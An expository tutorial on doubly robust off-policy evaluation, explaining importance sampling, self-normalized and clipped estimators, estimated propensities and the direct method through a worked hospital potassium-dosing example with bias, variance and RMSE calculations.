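# Doubly robust off-policy evaluation: estimating how safe a new policy is from an old policy's records

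## The problem: judging a new policy from an old policy's records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform, using only records collected under a different policy. Suppose a hospital gives potassium through a drip to patients whose blood levels are low. It has drafted a new dosing policy that gives the larger doses more often, and it wants to know whether that policy is safe. No patient has yet received a dose under the new policy, but the hospital has charts from its present one, which record each patient's condition, the dose and what happened next. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar example.

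Doubly robust estimation is one way to get an answer from such charts. It combines two older methods, one that reweights the recorded outcomes and one that predicts outcomes with a fitted model. Given enough records, its estimate will be right if either method rests on a correct model. Statisticians had used the idea on incomplete data for decades before *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) brought it to machine learning, for uses including web advertising, news recommendation and medicine. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) adds education, dialogue systems and robotics, all fields where testing a policy can be expensive, risky or unethical. AI companies have a similar worry about each new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* describes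 replaying old conversations with a candidate model before users have access to it.

### Averaging the charts, or simply trying it

The quickest calculation, the share of recorded patients who came through safely, gives a sound estimate of how safe the present policy is, but the hospital asked about the new policy. The new policy would give many of the same patients a different dose, and a chart shows only the outcome of the dose the patient actually got. Dudík and colleagues see this as the central difficulty, since the outcome is missing wherever the new policy would choose a different action from the recorded one.

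Averaging only over patients who got a large dose would give a better estimate if doctors had given large doses at random. But doctors give less potassium to patients with kidney disease, for example, so the large-dose records over-represent patients with healthy kidneys. Their average describes the results of large doses in the kind of patient who got them under the old policy, and the new policy might well give large doses to other patients.

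If a new policy for giving potassium is too aggressive, testing it on patients would reveal this by harming them. In the Australian medicines bulletin *High risk medication alert intravenous potassium chloride*, NPS warns that an injection that is too fast or too large may stop the heart within minutes. In France, the Haute Autorité de Santé (2021) lists potassium chloride among the five highest-risk medicines in *Who says potassium (KCI) says maximum vigilance*. It describes a trainee nurse who set a 24-hour infusion to run in one hour, which sent the patient to intensive care.

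A careful trial is also slow. In the TIGHT K trial, reported in *Potassium Supplementation and Prevention of Atrial Fibrillation After Cardiac Surgery* (2024), doctors at 23 heart-surgery centers in the UK and Germany randomly assigned 1,690 patients to one of two thresholds for giving potassium. Enrollment took a little over three years. New atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, occurred in 26.2% of patients under the higher threshold and 27.8% under the lower, close enough for the lower threshold to meet the trial's standard for "not worse". That trial tested whether patients could manage with less potassium than usual. A trial of giving more than usual would need a stronger justification before enrolling anyone, and an estimate from old charts is a reasonable place to look for one.

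### The one-step setting

The standard formal version of the problem is the contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler chooses among several machines and sees the payout only of the one played. "Contextual" means that the gambler also gets some information before each choice.

A record is a triple $(x, a, r)$. The context $x$ is what was known when the decision was made, here the patient's chart up to that point. The action $a$ is what the doctor did, here the dose. The reward $r$ scores the outcome, usually 1 if it was safe and 0 if it was harmful. Each record covers one decision and one outcome, and one patient's dose does not affect which patient arrives next. Treatments that involve many linked decisions need more complex methods.

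A policy $\pi$ gives each possible action a probability in each context, written $\pi(a \mid x)$. A rigid protocol is also a policy, and it puts probability 1 on a single dose. The logging policy $\pi_b$ is the one that was in use when the records were made (many papers call it the behavior policy, hence the $b$). The target policy $\pi_e$ is the new one being evaluated. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, matches the target policy with what medical statisticians call a treatment regime.

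The quantity of interest is the policy value, the average reward a policy would earn if the hospital deployed it:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x)\, q(x,a)\Big], \qquad q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid x, a\,].$$

Here $q(x,a)$ is the mean reward of action $a$ in context $x$. With 0/1 rewards, it is the probability that a given dose is safe for a given kind of patient. The sum averages those probabilities over the doses the policy might give, and the outer expectation averages over patients drawn from $D$. Every policy's value uses the same $q$ and $D$, so only the probabilities $\pi(a \mid x)$ differ between policies. Because $\pi_b$ chose the recorded actions, the plain average of the recorded rewards estimates $V(\pi_b)$. The task is to estimate $V(\pi_e)$ from the same records without knowing $q$. In *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation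 in contextual bandits*, Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) describe this as asking how the new policy would have done on patients who never received care under it.

### What has to be true of the records

Rawat points out that "off-policy" means only that the two policies differ. Any reason to believe that records from one are relevant to the other has to come from assumptions, and the estimators' guarantees depend on four of them.

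Support requires the logging policy to sometimes take every action the target policy takes, so $\pi_b(a \mid x) > 0$ whenever $\pi_e(a \mid x) > 0$. Mandyam and colleagues note that if a hospital has never prescribed a new drug, its charts contain no outcomes for judging a policy that recommends it. Other papers call this condition "positivity" or "weak overlap". It is useful to reserve "overlap" for how often the logging policy took the actions that the target policy favors. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) simulated a logging policy that chose evenly among 10,000 actions and a target policy that used only ten of them. Support was complete, but it took 100,000 records to reach the accuracy that 1,000 records gave when the logging policy concentrated on ten promising actions.

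The analyst also needs the propensities, the probabilities with which the logging policy chose the recorded actions. Software that picks at random can store the exact probability of each action as it acts. Doctors do not record these probabilities, so with hospital charts the analyst has to estimate them by fitting a model that predicts the dose from the context. The quality of the final estimate then depends partly on the quality of that model.

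No hidden confounding means that no unrecorded factor affected both the choice of action and the outcome. Formally, suppose each patient has a reward $r(a)$ for every action $a$, including the actions not taken. Among patients with the same $x$, the action taken must be statistically independent of these rewards. Software that randomizes its actions satisfies this condition by design, as long as its probabilities depend only on what it records. The condition fails if a doctor withholds the large dose because a patient looks frail but doesn't record the frailty in the chart.

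The notation $r(a)$ also depends on a smaller condition, which Uehara and colleagues list as consistency, that the recorded reward is the reward of the recorded action. Real records can violate this condition. In one incident that the Haute Autorité de Santé collected, a nurse confirmed potassium sachets in the software but gave the patient a syrup, at the wrong dose. An analyst reading that chart would attribute the syrup's outcome to the sachets.

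The remaining assumption is that contexts at deployment follow the same distribution $D$ as the contexts in the records. Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, observe that the standard methods rely on this assumption although it often fails. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) distinguishes a shift in policy, which off-policy evaluation is designed to correct, from a shift in contexts, which needs a separate correction.

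A change in contexts, such as the mix of patients, can mislead even a hospital that has already switched policies. In July 2025 an intensive care unit in London lowered the blood potassium level below which it gives supplements from 4.5 to 3.6 mmol/L. *Restrictive Potassium Supplementation Strategy in a General Intensive Care Unit* (Bhalla, Mizori and colleagues, 2026) compared one week before the change with one week after it. Patients had an abnormal heart rhythm at the start of 36.7% of potassium treatments in the earlier week and 14.9% in the later week. Bhalla, Mizori and colleagues attribute this large drop to a different mix of patients rather than to the new policy: atrial fibrillation was present at the start of 63 treatments in the first week and 3 in the second. One group had 22 patients and the other had 26, and some patients needed more than ten treatments, so a few people could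 have changed the totals substantially.

### Bias, variance and RMSE

An estimator is a procedure for computing a number $\hat V$ from a set of records. Another set of the same size from the same hospital would give a somewhat different number. Bias is the estimator's average error over all the sets of records that could have been collected, $\mathbb{E}[\hat V] - V(\pi_e)$. Variance is the average squared difference between $\hat V$ and its own average, $\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V - \mathbb{E}[\hat V])^2\big]$.

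To get a single measure of error, write the miss $\hat V - V(\pi_e)$ as the sum of two pieces, $\hat V - \mathbb{E}[\hat V]$ and the bias. Squaring the sum and averaging leaves no cross term, because the random piece averages to zero while the bias is a constant. So

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V - V(\pi_e))^2\big] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

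The root mean squared error (RMSE) is in the same units as the safe rate, so an RMSE of 0.05 means a typical miss of about five percentage points. An unbiased estimator can have a higher RMSE than a biased one. For example, an estimator with no bias and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.08 has an RMSE of 0.08, while one with a bias of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.04 has an RMSE of 0.05. More records shrink the variance, but they don't reduce a bias that comes from estimating the wrong quantity.

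Computing an RMSE requires the true value. Researchers who compare estimators design their tests so that they have it. Mandyam and colleagues, for example, get it by simulation or, with hospital data, from patients whose doctors followed the target policy. An analyst who has to judge a policy before anyone uses it doesn't have the true value, so they can't check their estimate this way.

### A worked example

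The smallest useful case has one context and two actions. All patients look the same in the records, and the doctor gives each one either a cautious dose or a bold one. Some real data come close to this case. *PERRY* (2025), a study of evaluation methods, uses records of patients who got less than 20 mEq/L of potassium as the old policy's data and records of patients who got 20 or more as the new policy's.

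| | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| True safe rate, $q(a)$ | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Logging policy, $\pi_b(a)$ | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Target policy, $\pi_e(a)$ | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Expected count in 1,000 records | 900 | 100 |
| Safe outcomes among them | 855 | 70 |

The formula for the policy value gives

$$V(\pi_b) = 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.925, \qquad V(\pi_e) = 0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.70 = 0.80.$$

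The hospital will release a new policy only if its safe rate is at least 0.85. At 0.80 the target policy should fail. (A milder version would pass as long as it chose the bold dose no more than 40% of the time.)

The analyst does not know the true rates in the top row of the table, or the 0.80 that follows from them. The analyst has only the probabilities of both policies and a set of records with counts close to those in the bottom two rows. The example uses one context so that a reader can check the arithmetic by hand. With only one context, the analyst could simply average the outcomes for each dose, but real data often have too many contexts for that. The hospital data in *CANDOR* have 652 records for more than 13,000 possible contexts, so most contexts have no record at all, let alone one for every dose.

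If the analyst estimates the target policy's value with the plain average of the recorded outcomes, the estimate will be close to 0.925, with a bias of 0.125. With 1,000 records its standard deviation is only about 0.008, so the RMSE is also about 0.125, nearly all of it from bias. With 100,000 records the standard deviation drops below 0.001, but the RMSE stays about the same. The average would exceed the 0.85 threshold in practically every set of records the hospital could have collected, so the hospital would approve a policy that harms 20% of patients, up from 7.5% under the present one.

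## Importance sampling: reweighting what was recorded

In the example's 1,000 records, doctors gave about 900 cautious doses and 100 bold ones, while the new policy would have given the same patients about 400 cautious doses and 600 bold ones. Importance sampling (IS) keeps the recorded outcomes but changes how much each one counts. Each outcome after a bold dose gets a weight of six, because the new policy gives that dose six times as often, and each outcome after a cautious dose gets a weight of a little less than half.

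In general, each record gets an importance weight $\rho_i$, and the estimate is the average of the weighted rewards:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_e(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid x_i)}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i\, r_i.$$

Many papers call this estimator inverse propensity scoring or inverse probability weighting. In the example, the weights are $0.4/0.9 = 0.444$ and $0.6/0.1 = 6$. With the expected counts, the estimate is $(855 \times 0.444 + 70 \times 6)/1000 = 0.80$, which is the true value.

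### Why the estimate is unbiased

Fix a context $x$. The logging policy picks action $a$ with probability $\pi_b(a \mid x)$, so the expected weighted reward is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[\rho\, r \mid x] &= \sum_{a:\ \pi_b(a \mid x) > 0} \pi_b(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_e(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)}\; q(x,a) \\ &= \sum_{a} \pi_e(a \mid x)\, q(x,a).\end{aligned}$$

Averaging over contexts gives $V(\pi_e)$. The propensities cancel, and no model of the rewards is needed.

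The step to the second line relies on support. The first sum covers only actions that the logging policy can take, and the second covers all actions, so they agree only if the target policy never takes an action that the logging policy cannot. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) gives the bias when support fails. The unsupported actions drop out of the sum, as if each had earned a reward of 0. If doctors had never given the bold dose, the expected estimate would be 0.38, which is the cautious dose's contribution alone.

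The idea comes from survey statistics. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, showed how to estimate a population total when some units are more likely to be sampled than others. Their estimator divides each sampled value by its probability of being included and adds up the results, so a household with a 1-in-50 chance of selection counts as 50 households. In off-policy evaluation, each patient has one possible outcome per dose. The doctor's choice of dose determines which outcome is recorded, and the propensity is the probability of that choice.

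### Where the noise comes from

Being right on average is little comfort if single estimates vary widely. Tang and Wiens split the variance of one weighted reward into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\rho r) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{x}\big[v(x)\big]}_{\text{patients}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{a \sim \pi_b}(\rho\, q(x,a))\big]}_{\text{actions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_b}\big[\rho^2 \sigma^2(x,a)\big]}_{\text{outcomes}}$$

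Here $v(x) = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x)\, q(x,a)$ is the target policy's mean reward in context $x$, and $\sigma^2(x,a)$ is the variance of the reward given the context and action. The patient part comes from which patients happened to arrive, and it would remain even if the hospital deployed the new policy and measured the results directly. The action part comes from which doses the doctors happened to choose. The outcome part comes from random variation in the outcome after the dose is given, multiplied by the squared weight.

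In the example all patients look alike, so the patient part is zero. The action part is 1.284, because a cautious record contributes 0.42 on average and a bold one 4.2, so the estimate changes with the number of bold doses. The outcome part is 0.764, nearly all from bold doses. The total is 2.05 per record, which gives a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) of $\sqrt{2.05/1000} = 0.045$. This is much better than the plain average, which missed by 0.125 almost every time. But the estimate would still exceed 0.85 in roughly one set of records in seven, and the hospital would then approve a policy that should fail.

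Weights can add noise even when no correction is needed. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Doucet and colleagues, 2023) considers the extreme case where the action has no effect on the outcome. The plain average of the recorded rewards would then be a sound estimate of any policy's value, but IS would still multiply some rewards by a small number and others by a large one.

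A common summary of how uneven the weights are is the effective sample size, due to the statistician Leslie Kish:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \rho_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all the weights are the same. In the example it is $1000^2/3778$, or about 265. This is only a rough guide, because the formula ignores the rewards, and plain IS does worse here than the figure suggests. If the hospital had deployed the policy, 78 patients would have been enough for a standard error of 0.045.

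### Counting harm instead of safety

Suppose the analyst scores harm as 1 and safety as 0, estimates the harm rate from the same records, and subtracts it from 1. The standard error falls from 0.045 to 0.032, even though only the scoring has changed.

To see why, suppose doctors happened to give 110 bold doses instead of 100, and the recorded safe rates were exactly 0.95 and 0.70. The IS estimates are then 0.838 for the safe rate and 0.218 for the harm rate. Every patient was either safe or harmed, but the two estimates add up to 1.056. That sum is the average weight, which should be 1 but varies with the number of bold doses. Adding a constant $C$ to every reward raises the true value by $C$, but it raises the IS estimate by $C$ times the average weight. Scoring safety as 1 makes most rewards 1, which acts like adding a large constant, so noise in the weights affects the estimate more.

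Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, identify this as a serious defect when a program searches for the policy with the lowest estimated harm. The program can reach an estimate of zero by choosing policies that avoid the recorded actions, so that every weight is zero. They recommend the self-normalized estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

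$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i\, r_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}.$$

With 110 bold doses, self-normalized importance sampling (IS) gives a safe rate of 0.794 and a harm rate of 0.206, which add up to 1. Each estimate is a weighted average of recorded rewards, so it can't fall outside their range. With plain IS and 100 records, about one estimate in eleven would put the safe rate above 1. Normalizing the weights introduces a small bias, which vanishes as records accumulate.

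Subtracting a baseline is another way to remove the same noise. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, study the estimator

$$\hat V_\beta = \beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho_i\,(r_i - \beta),$$

which is unbiased for any fixed $\beta$. Plain IS is the case $\beta = 0$, and estimating harm and subtracting it from 1 is the case $\beta = 1$. They prove that in large samples self-normalization has the same error as setting $\beta$ to the policy value itself. The best constant is $\beta^* = \operatorname{Cov}(\rho, \rho r)/\operatorname{Var}(\rho)$, which does at least as well. Their variance formulas give these figures for the example:

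| Estimator | Baseline $\beta$ | Variance per record | Standard error, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IS, safe rate | 0 | 2.05 | 0.0453 |
| Plain IS, harm rate | 1 | 1.05 | 0.0324 |
| Self-normalized IS (large samples) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0284 |
| Best constant baseline | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.0276 |

Any sensible baseline provides most of the gain, and the last step from 0.80 to 0.68 hardly matters here. Jeunen and Gupta expect a larger gap when the two policies differ more, and they still regard self-normalization as a convenient default for very small samples. But in experiments on simulated data, Taufiq and colleagues found that self-normalization reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, changed it little in others, and sometimes increased it slightly.

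### Clipping the weights

Clipping replaces every weight above some cap $M$ with $M$. This keeps any single record from dominating the estimate, so the variance falls. But the clipped records count for less than they should, and when rewards are 0 or 1, this lowers the expected estimate, whether a reward of 1 marks a safe outcome or a harmful one.

With a cap of 5 in the example, the bold weight drops from 6 to 5 and the expected estimate from 0.80 to 0.73. With 1,000 records, the standard error falls from 0.045 to 0.037, but the bias of 0.07 raises the RMSE to 0.079. With only 100 records, clipping slightly lowers the RMSE, from 0.143 to 0.137. The right cap therefore depends on the number of records. Dudík and colleagues mention a similar method, raising very small propensities to a minimum value before dividing by them.

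### Propensities that have to be estimated

So far the analyst has known that doctors give the bold dose 10% of the time. Suppose the analyst believes it is 20%. The weights become 0.5 and 3, and the expected estimate is $0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.70 \times 3 = 0.6375$. More records won't help. If the analyst believes it is 5%, the expected estimate is 1.20, an impossible safe rate. Dudík and colleagues give the general expression for the expected error, where $\hat\pi_b$ is the assumed propensity:

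$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{IS}}] - V(\pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ a \sim \pi_e}\Big[q(x,a)\Big(\frac{\pi_b(a \mid x)}{\hat\pi_b(a \mid x)} - 1\Big)\Big].$$

The error depends on the ratio of the true propensity to the assumed one, so a mistake of a few percentage points matters most for rare actions. Assuming 11% instead of 10% lowers the expected estimate to 0.766. *Safe Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Narita, Yasui and Yata, 2020) shows that the expected IS estimate has a nonzero derivative with respect to the propensities at their true values, so even small errors in them shift the estimate. Self-normalization does not fix this. With the 20% assumption, it would change the estimate from 0.6375 to 0.85, exactly the hospital's threshold.

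Surprisingly, estimated propensities can give a more precise estimate than the true ones. If the analyst of the records with 110 bold doses uses the observed frequency, 11%, instead of the true probability, 10%, the bold weight becomes $0.6/0.11 = 5.45$ instead of 6, and the estimate is 0.80 again. The observed frequencies correct for what doctors actually did in these records rather than what they do on average. This removes the noise from the choice of dose and leaves a large-sample variance of 0.76 per record, all of it from outcomes.

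*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) tested this in simulated tasks with many steps, including a small grid world and robot control. Estimating the logging policy from the same records used for the evaluation often gave lower error than using the true policy. It also often gave lower error than estimating the logging policy from a separate data set, which is expected if the gain comes from correcting chance imbalances in the evaluation records. The paper proves that the large-sample variance is no higher than with the true propensities if the fitted model can represent the true logging policy. It warns that a model flexible enough to overfit may bring the high variance back.

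Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, explain the effect in the one-step case. IS with propensities estimated from simple counts is algebraically identical to a doubly robust estimator whose reward model is the average recorded reward for each action, even though the analyst never explicitly fits a reward model. They also show that, in large samples, letting the estimated propensities depend on the context can help even when the logging policy ignored it. In small samples, this can increase the bias.

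### How often it fails, and what gives warning

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, measured these problems in a common kind of decision. An organization can treat only a fraction $k$ of a population, so it scores everyone and treats those with the highest scores. The target policy is deterministic, so each weight is either 0 (if the recorded action differs from the policy's) or 1 divided by the propensity. Li used five data sets, including two marketing trials and a study of infant health, and generated the logs artificially so that the propensities were known exactly. No propensity was below 0.02, so no weight exceeded 50.

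Li varied how far the logging policy disagreed with the target. One logging policy used the target's own scores, another used those of a rival model, and another used scores unrelated to either. An estimate failed if its median error over ten repetitions exceeded 10% of the reference value. With the least random logging that Li tested in the main comparison, the results were:

| Logging policy built from | Median ESS as a share of records | Median largest weight | IS failures |
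|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own scores | 0.56 | 4.0 | 8.3% |
| A rival model's scores | 0.42 | 16.2 | 13.3% |
| Unrelated scores | 0.19 | 50.0 | 31.7% |

When the logging policy used the target policy's scores, making it less random had little effect by itself, at least over the range in this comparison. Disagreement between the two policies about whom to treat raised the error. Clipping didn't help, because the noise came from many moderately large weights and not from a few enormous ones. It began to help when Li allowed smaller propensities, and with a minimum of 0.005 it cut the median relative error from 0.111 to 0.090. Self-normalization was more useful. Its median relative errors averaged 0.042 on the data sets with exactly known values, against 0.057 for plain IS.

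Estimating the propensities did more harm than anything else Li tried. The share of failures for IS rose from 6.3% with exact propensities to between 37% and 63%, depending on the model, while the doubly robust estimator's error barely changed. The rise is consistent with Hanna and Zhou, whose result needs a model that can represent the logging policy. Li acknowledges that the logging policies in this test were hard to recover, and the best estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the true values. Li also fitted each propensity model on different records from those it weighted, so the weights don't correct for chance imbalances. Hospital charts could fall anywhere between Li's case and Hanna and Zhou's.

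An analyst can compute several warning signs without knowing the true value. Li examined the effective sample size as a share of the records, the largest weight, and the share of cases in which the logging policy had less than a 5% chance of taking the target's action. Each had a rank correlation of about 0.4 in absolute value with the actual error of IS. Li then set cut-offs for the two shares and applied them to simulated outcomes that had not been used to set them. IS failed in 52% of the flagged cases and 7% of the rest.

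These signs are better for choosing between sets of records than for judging policies on one set. When Li used the effective sample size to rank target policies on a single set, it was right only 58% of the time. The cut-offs also did not work for sets of other sizes.

The warning signs also depend on the propensities. When Li replaced the propensities with a single overall treatment rate, the cases that looked safest by effective sample size had the largest errors. The effective sample size can also mislead an analyst at the hospital who wrongly assumes that doctors choose between the doses by a coin flip. The weights would be 0.8 and 1.2, and the effective sample size would be 980 out of 1,000. The self-normalized estimate would be about 0.91, and the policy would pass.

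The analyst could detect this mistake by checking the average weight. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that it should be close to 1 when the propensities are right. Here it is 0.84, much further from 1 than chance could produce with 1,000 records. But if the analyst estimates the propensities from the observed frequency of each dose, the average weight in this example is exactly 1 by construction, even if doctors chose doses based on something the analyst left out, such as kidney disease.

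## The direct method: predicting outcomes with a reward model

The direct method (DM) uses neither weights nor propensities. The analyst fits a reward model, $\hat q(x,a)$, which predicts the mean reward of an action in a context. For the hospital this could be a logistic regression that predicts a safe outcome from the chart and the dose. The analyst then takes each recorded patient, sets aside the dose that patient actually got, and computes a prediction for every dose the new policy might give. The estimate averages these predictions over doses, using the target policy's probabilities, and then over patients:

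$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a).$$

Standard prediction software can fit the reward model, and the method works even when the propensities are unknown. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes advertising systems in which auctions and business rules alter the ranking model's choice before an ad appears, and the logs contain no probability for the final result.

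### What the bias depends on

For a fixed reward model, the expected error of the estimate is the model's average error over the target policy's actions:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DM}}] - V(\pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ a \sim \pi_e}\big[\hat q(x,a) - q(x,a)\big].$$

The reward model's errors can cancel when they are in opposite directions, and errors on actions the target policy never takes don't affect the estimate. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) point out that the method is weak because the analyst fits the model without reference to the target policy. A least-squares fit, for example, minimizes squared error over the recorded actions, which the logging policy chose.

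In the worked example, a reward model that ignores the dose and predicts one safe rate for everybody fits best when that rate is 0.925. An analyst can leave the dose out without noticing, for example by fitting a shallow decision tree that splits only on stronger predictors.

| Error of the model that ignores the dose | Over the logging policy's actions | Over the target policy's actions |
|---|---|---|
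| Average error | 0 | +0.125 |
| Root mean squared error of $\hat q$ | 0.075 | 0.175 |

The estimate is the plain average of the recorded outcomes again, with the same standard error of 0.008, and the unsafe policy passes.

Checking the model on held-out records would hardly help. Its mean squared error there is 0.069, only slightly above the 0.064 that a model using the true rates would get, because most of the error comes from randomness in the outcomes. Both models also get 92.5% of yes-or-no predictions right, because both predict "safe" for every patient.

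Checking the model's squared error over the target policy's actions does help. Jain, Braun and Imaizumi (2026) show in *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* that the squared bias can't exceed this error. Here the bound is $0.175^2$ and the squared bias is $0.125^2$.

Hotel searches from the booking site Rocketmiles, which had tested two ranking policies on live users, show the same mismatch. In *Benchmarking the Direct Method for Off-Policy Bandit Evaluation*, Park, Kim and colleagues fitted a random forest to the new policy's records to predict reward, a score for how far users got toward booking. On held-out searches under the new policy, the model's average prediction was within 0.0004 of the average reward. On the old policy's searches, it was 0.023 too high, compared with a true average of 0.137. Yet the typical error on single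 predictions was lower for the old policy's searches (0.132) than for the new policy's (0.158). The ranking policies used some data fields that the model lacked, so missing context may explain part of the bias.

### Where the errors come from, and which ones more data cures

If a reward model is too simple to represent the true outcomes, its estimate can converge to a wrong value as records accumulate (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016, *Bootstrapping with Models*). The model that ignores the dose has this problem. A richer model, such as one with a separate safe rate for each dose, fixes it.

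Leaving out a context variable causes an error that is just as persistent. Suppose that a fifth of the hospital's patients have kidney disease, and that doctors give the bold dose to 2% of them and to 12% of everyone else. The bold dose is safe for 46% of patients with kidney disease and 71% of the others. About 96% of the recorded bold doses went to patients without kidney disease, so the recorded safe rate is 70%. If everyone got the bold dose, the rate would be 66%. A model without the kidney variable will predict 70% no matter how many records it has.

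Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification*, measured the effect of such an omission at the advertising company Criteo, though for choosing a policy rather than evaluating one. When they fitted the reward model for banner designs with only some of the context features, the resulting policy got 92% to 95% as many clicks as the full model's policy in a live test. Another method, which used the logging policy's probabilities to separate the banner's effect from the context's, got 98% to 99% with the same reduced features. Most of the loss therefore came from confounding rather than from having less information.

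Regularization, which pulls a model's estimates toward some default to reduce noise, is a milder problem. Suppose the analyst pulls each dose's safe rate toward 0.925 by adding 100 imaginary patients with that average outcome. The cautious rate hardly changes, but the bold rate rises from 0.70 to 0.81 because it is based on only 100 real patients. The estimate becomes 0.867 and the policy passes. With 10,000 records and the same 100 imaginary patients per dose, the estimate is 0.812. The error shrinks toward zero as records are added, as long as the analyst doesn't strengthen the pull in proportion.

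Penalizing the other predictors can also distort the estimated effect of the action, which *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016) calls "regularization-induced confounding". If the penalty shrinks the coefficient for kidney disease, the model attributes some of the harm from kidney disease to the cautious dose, which those patients usually got, and the bold dose looks safer than it is. According to *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017), the danger is greatest when the context largely determines the outcome and the action matters little. Gilotte and colleagues report this pattern in online advertising, where the chance of a click can vary a hundredfold with the context but typically varies less than twofold between a good recommendation and an average one. The 2017 paper and *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized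 Treatment Rules* (2026) both reduce the bias by adding an estimated propensity to the model's inputs, so the analyst has to model the doctors' choices after all.

The remaining source of error is extrapolation. With more records, the hospital can eventually learn the safe rate of a dose that doctors have given to only a few patients, but the prediction for a dose they have never given depends entirely on an assumption, such as that risk rises in a straight line with the dose. Malmir and colleagues prove a bound on the direct method's error that separates these cases. With a suitable model and enough data, the only part of the bound left is the share of the target policy's actions for which the logging policy provides little or no support. In their simulations with the least overlap, that share was about 43%. They recommend live tests when this share is large, but for the hospital that would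 mean running the trial it hoped to avoid.

### When the biased estimate is still closer

In the example, the variance per record is 2.05 for plain IS and only 0.07 for the model that ignores the dose, so with few records the biased estimate can have the lower RMSE. The two methods have equal RMSE when the difference in variance, divided by $n$, equals the squared bias:

$$n = \frac{2.049 - 0.069}{0.125^2} \approx 127.$$

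| Records | RMSE, DM ignoring the dose | RMSE, plain IS | RMSE, DM with one rate per dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.130 | 0.202 | 0.139 |
| 100 | 0.128 | 0.143 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

With fewer than about 127 records, the biased estimate is more accurate than plain IS. With 50 records, it is also more accurate than the correct reward model, which estimates the bold dose's outcomes from about five patients. Self-normalized IS needs only about 50 records to match the biased estimate. A reward model with half the bias would remain more accurate than plain IS up to about 500 records.

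The pattern is similar on benchmark data. *From Weighting to Modeling* (Zhu, 2026) compared five estimators on nine classification data sets, and the direct method with a linear reward model had the largest RMSE on seven. It beat IS on the other two, which were the smallest, with 107 and 168 evaluation records.

An estimator with a lower RMSE can still lead to worse decisions. With 100 records, the model that ignores the dose has a lower RMSE than plain IS, but relying on it means approving the unsafe policy almost every time, compared with roughly a third of the time for plain IS.

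### Intervals that are too narrow

If the analyst treats the fitted reward model as exact, the only uncertainty left is which patients happened to arrive. The variance formula that Dudík and colleagues give for the direct method makes this simplification:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{DM}}) = \frac{1}{n}\operatorname{Var}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x)\,\hat q(x,a)\Big].$$

In the worked example all patients look alike, so the formula gives a standard error of zero for any reward model. But the actual standard error with the one-rate-per-dose model is 0.028, and nearly all of it comes from estimating the bold dose's safe rate on about 100 patients.

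Bootstrapping can account for the uncertainty from fitting the reward model. The analyst draws $n$ records at random from the data, with replacement, refits the model, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. For the model with one rate per dose, the spread of these estimates would give a 95% interval from about 0.75 to 0.85. If the analyst resamples the patients but keeps the original model, the interval will be too narrow.

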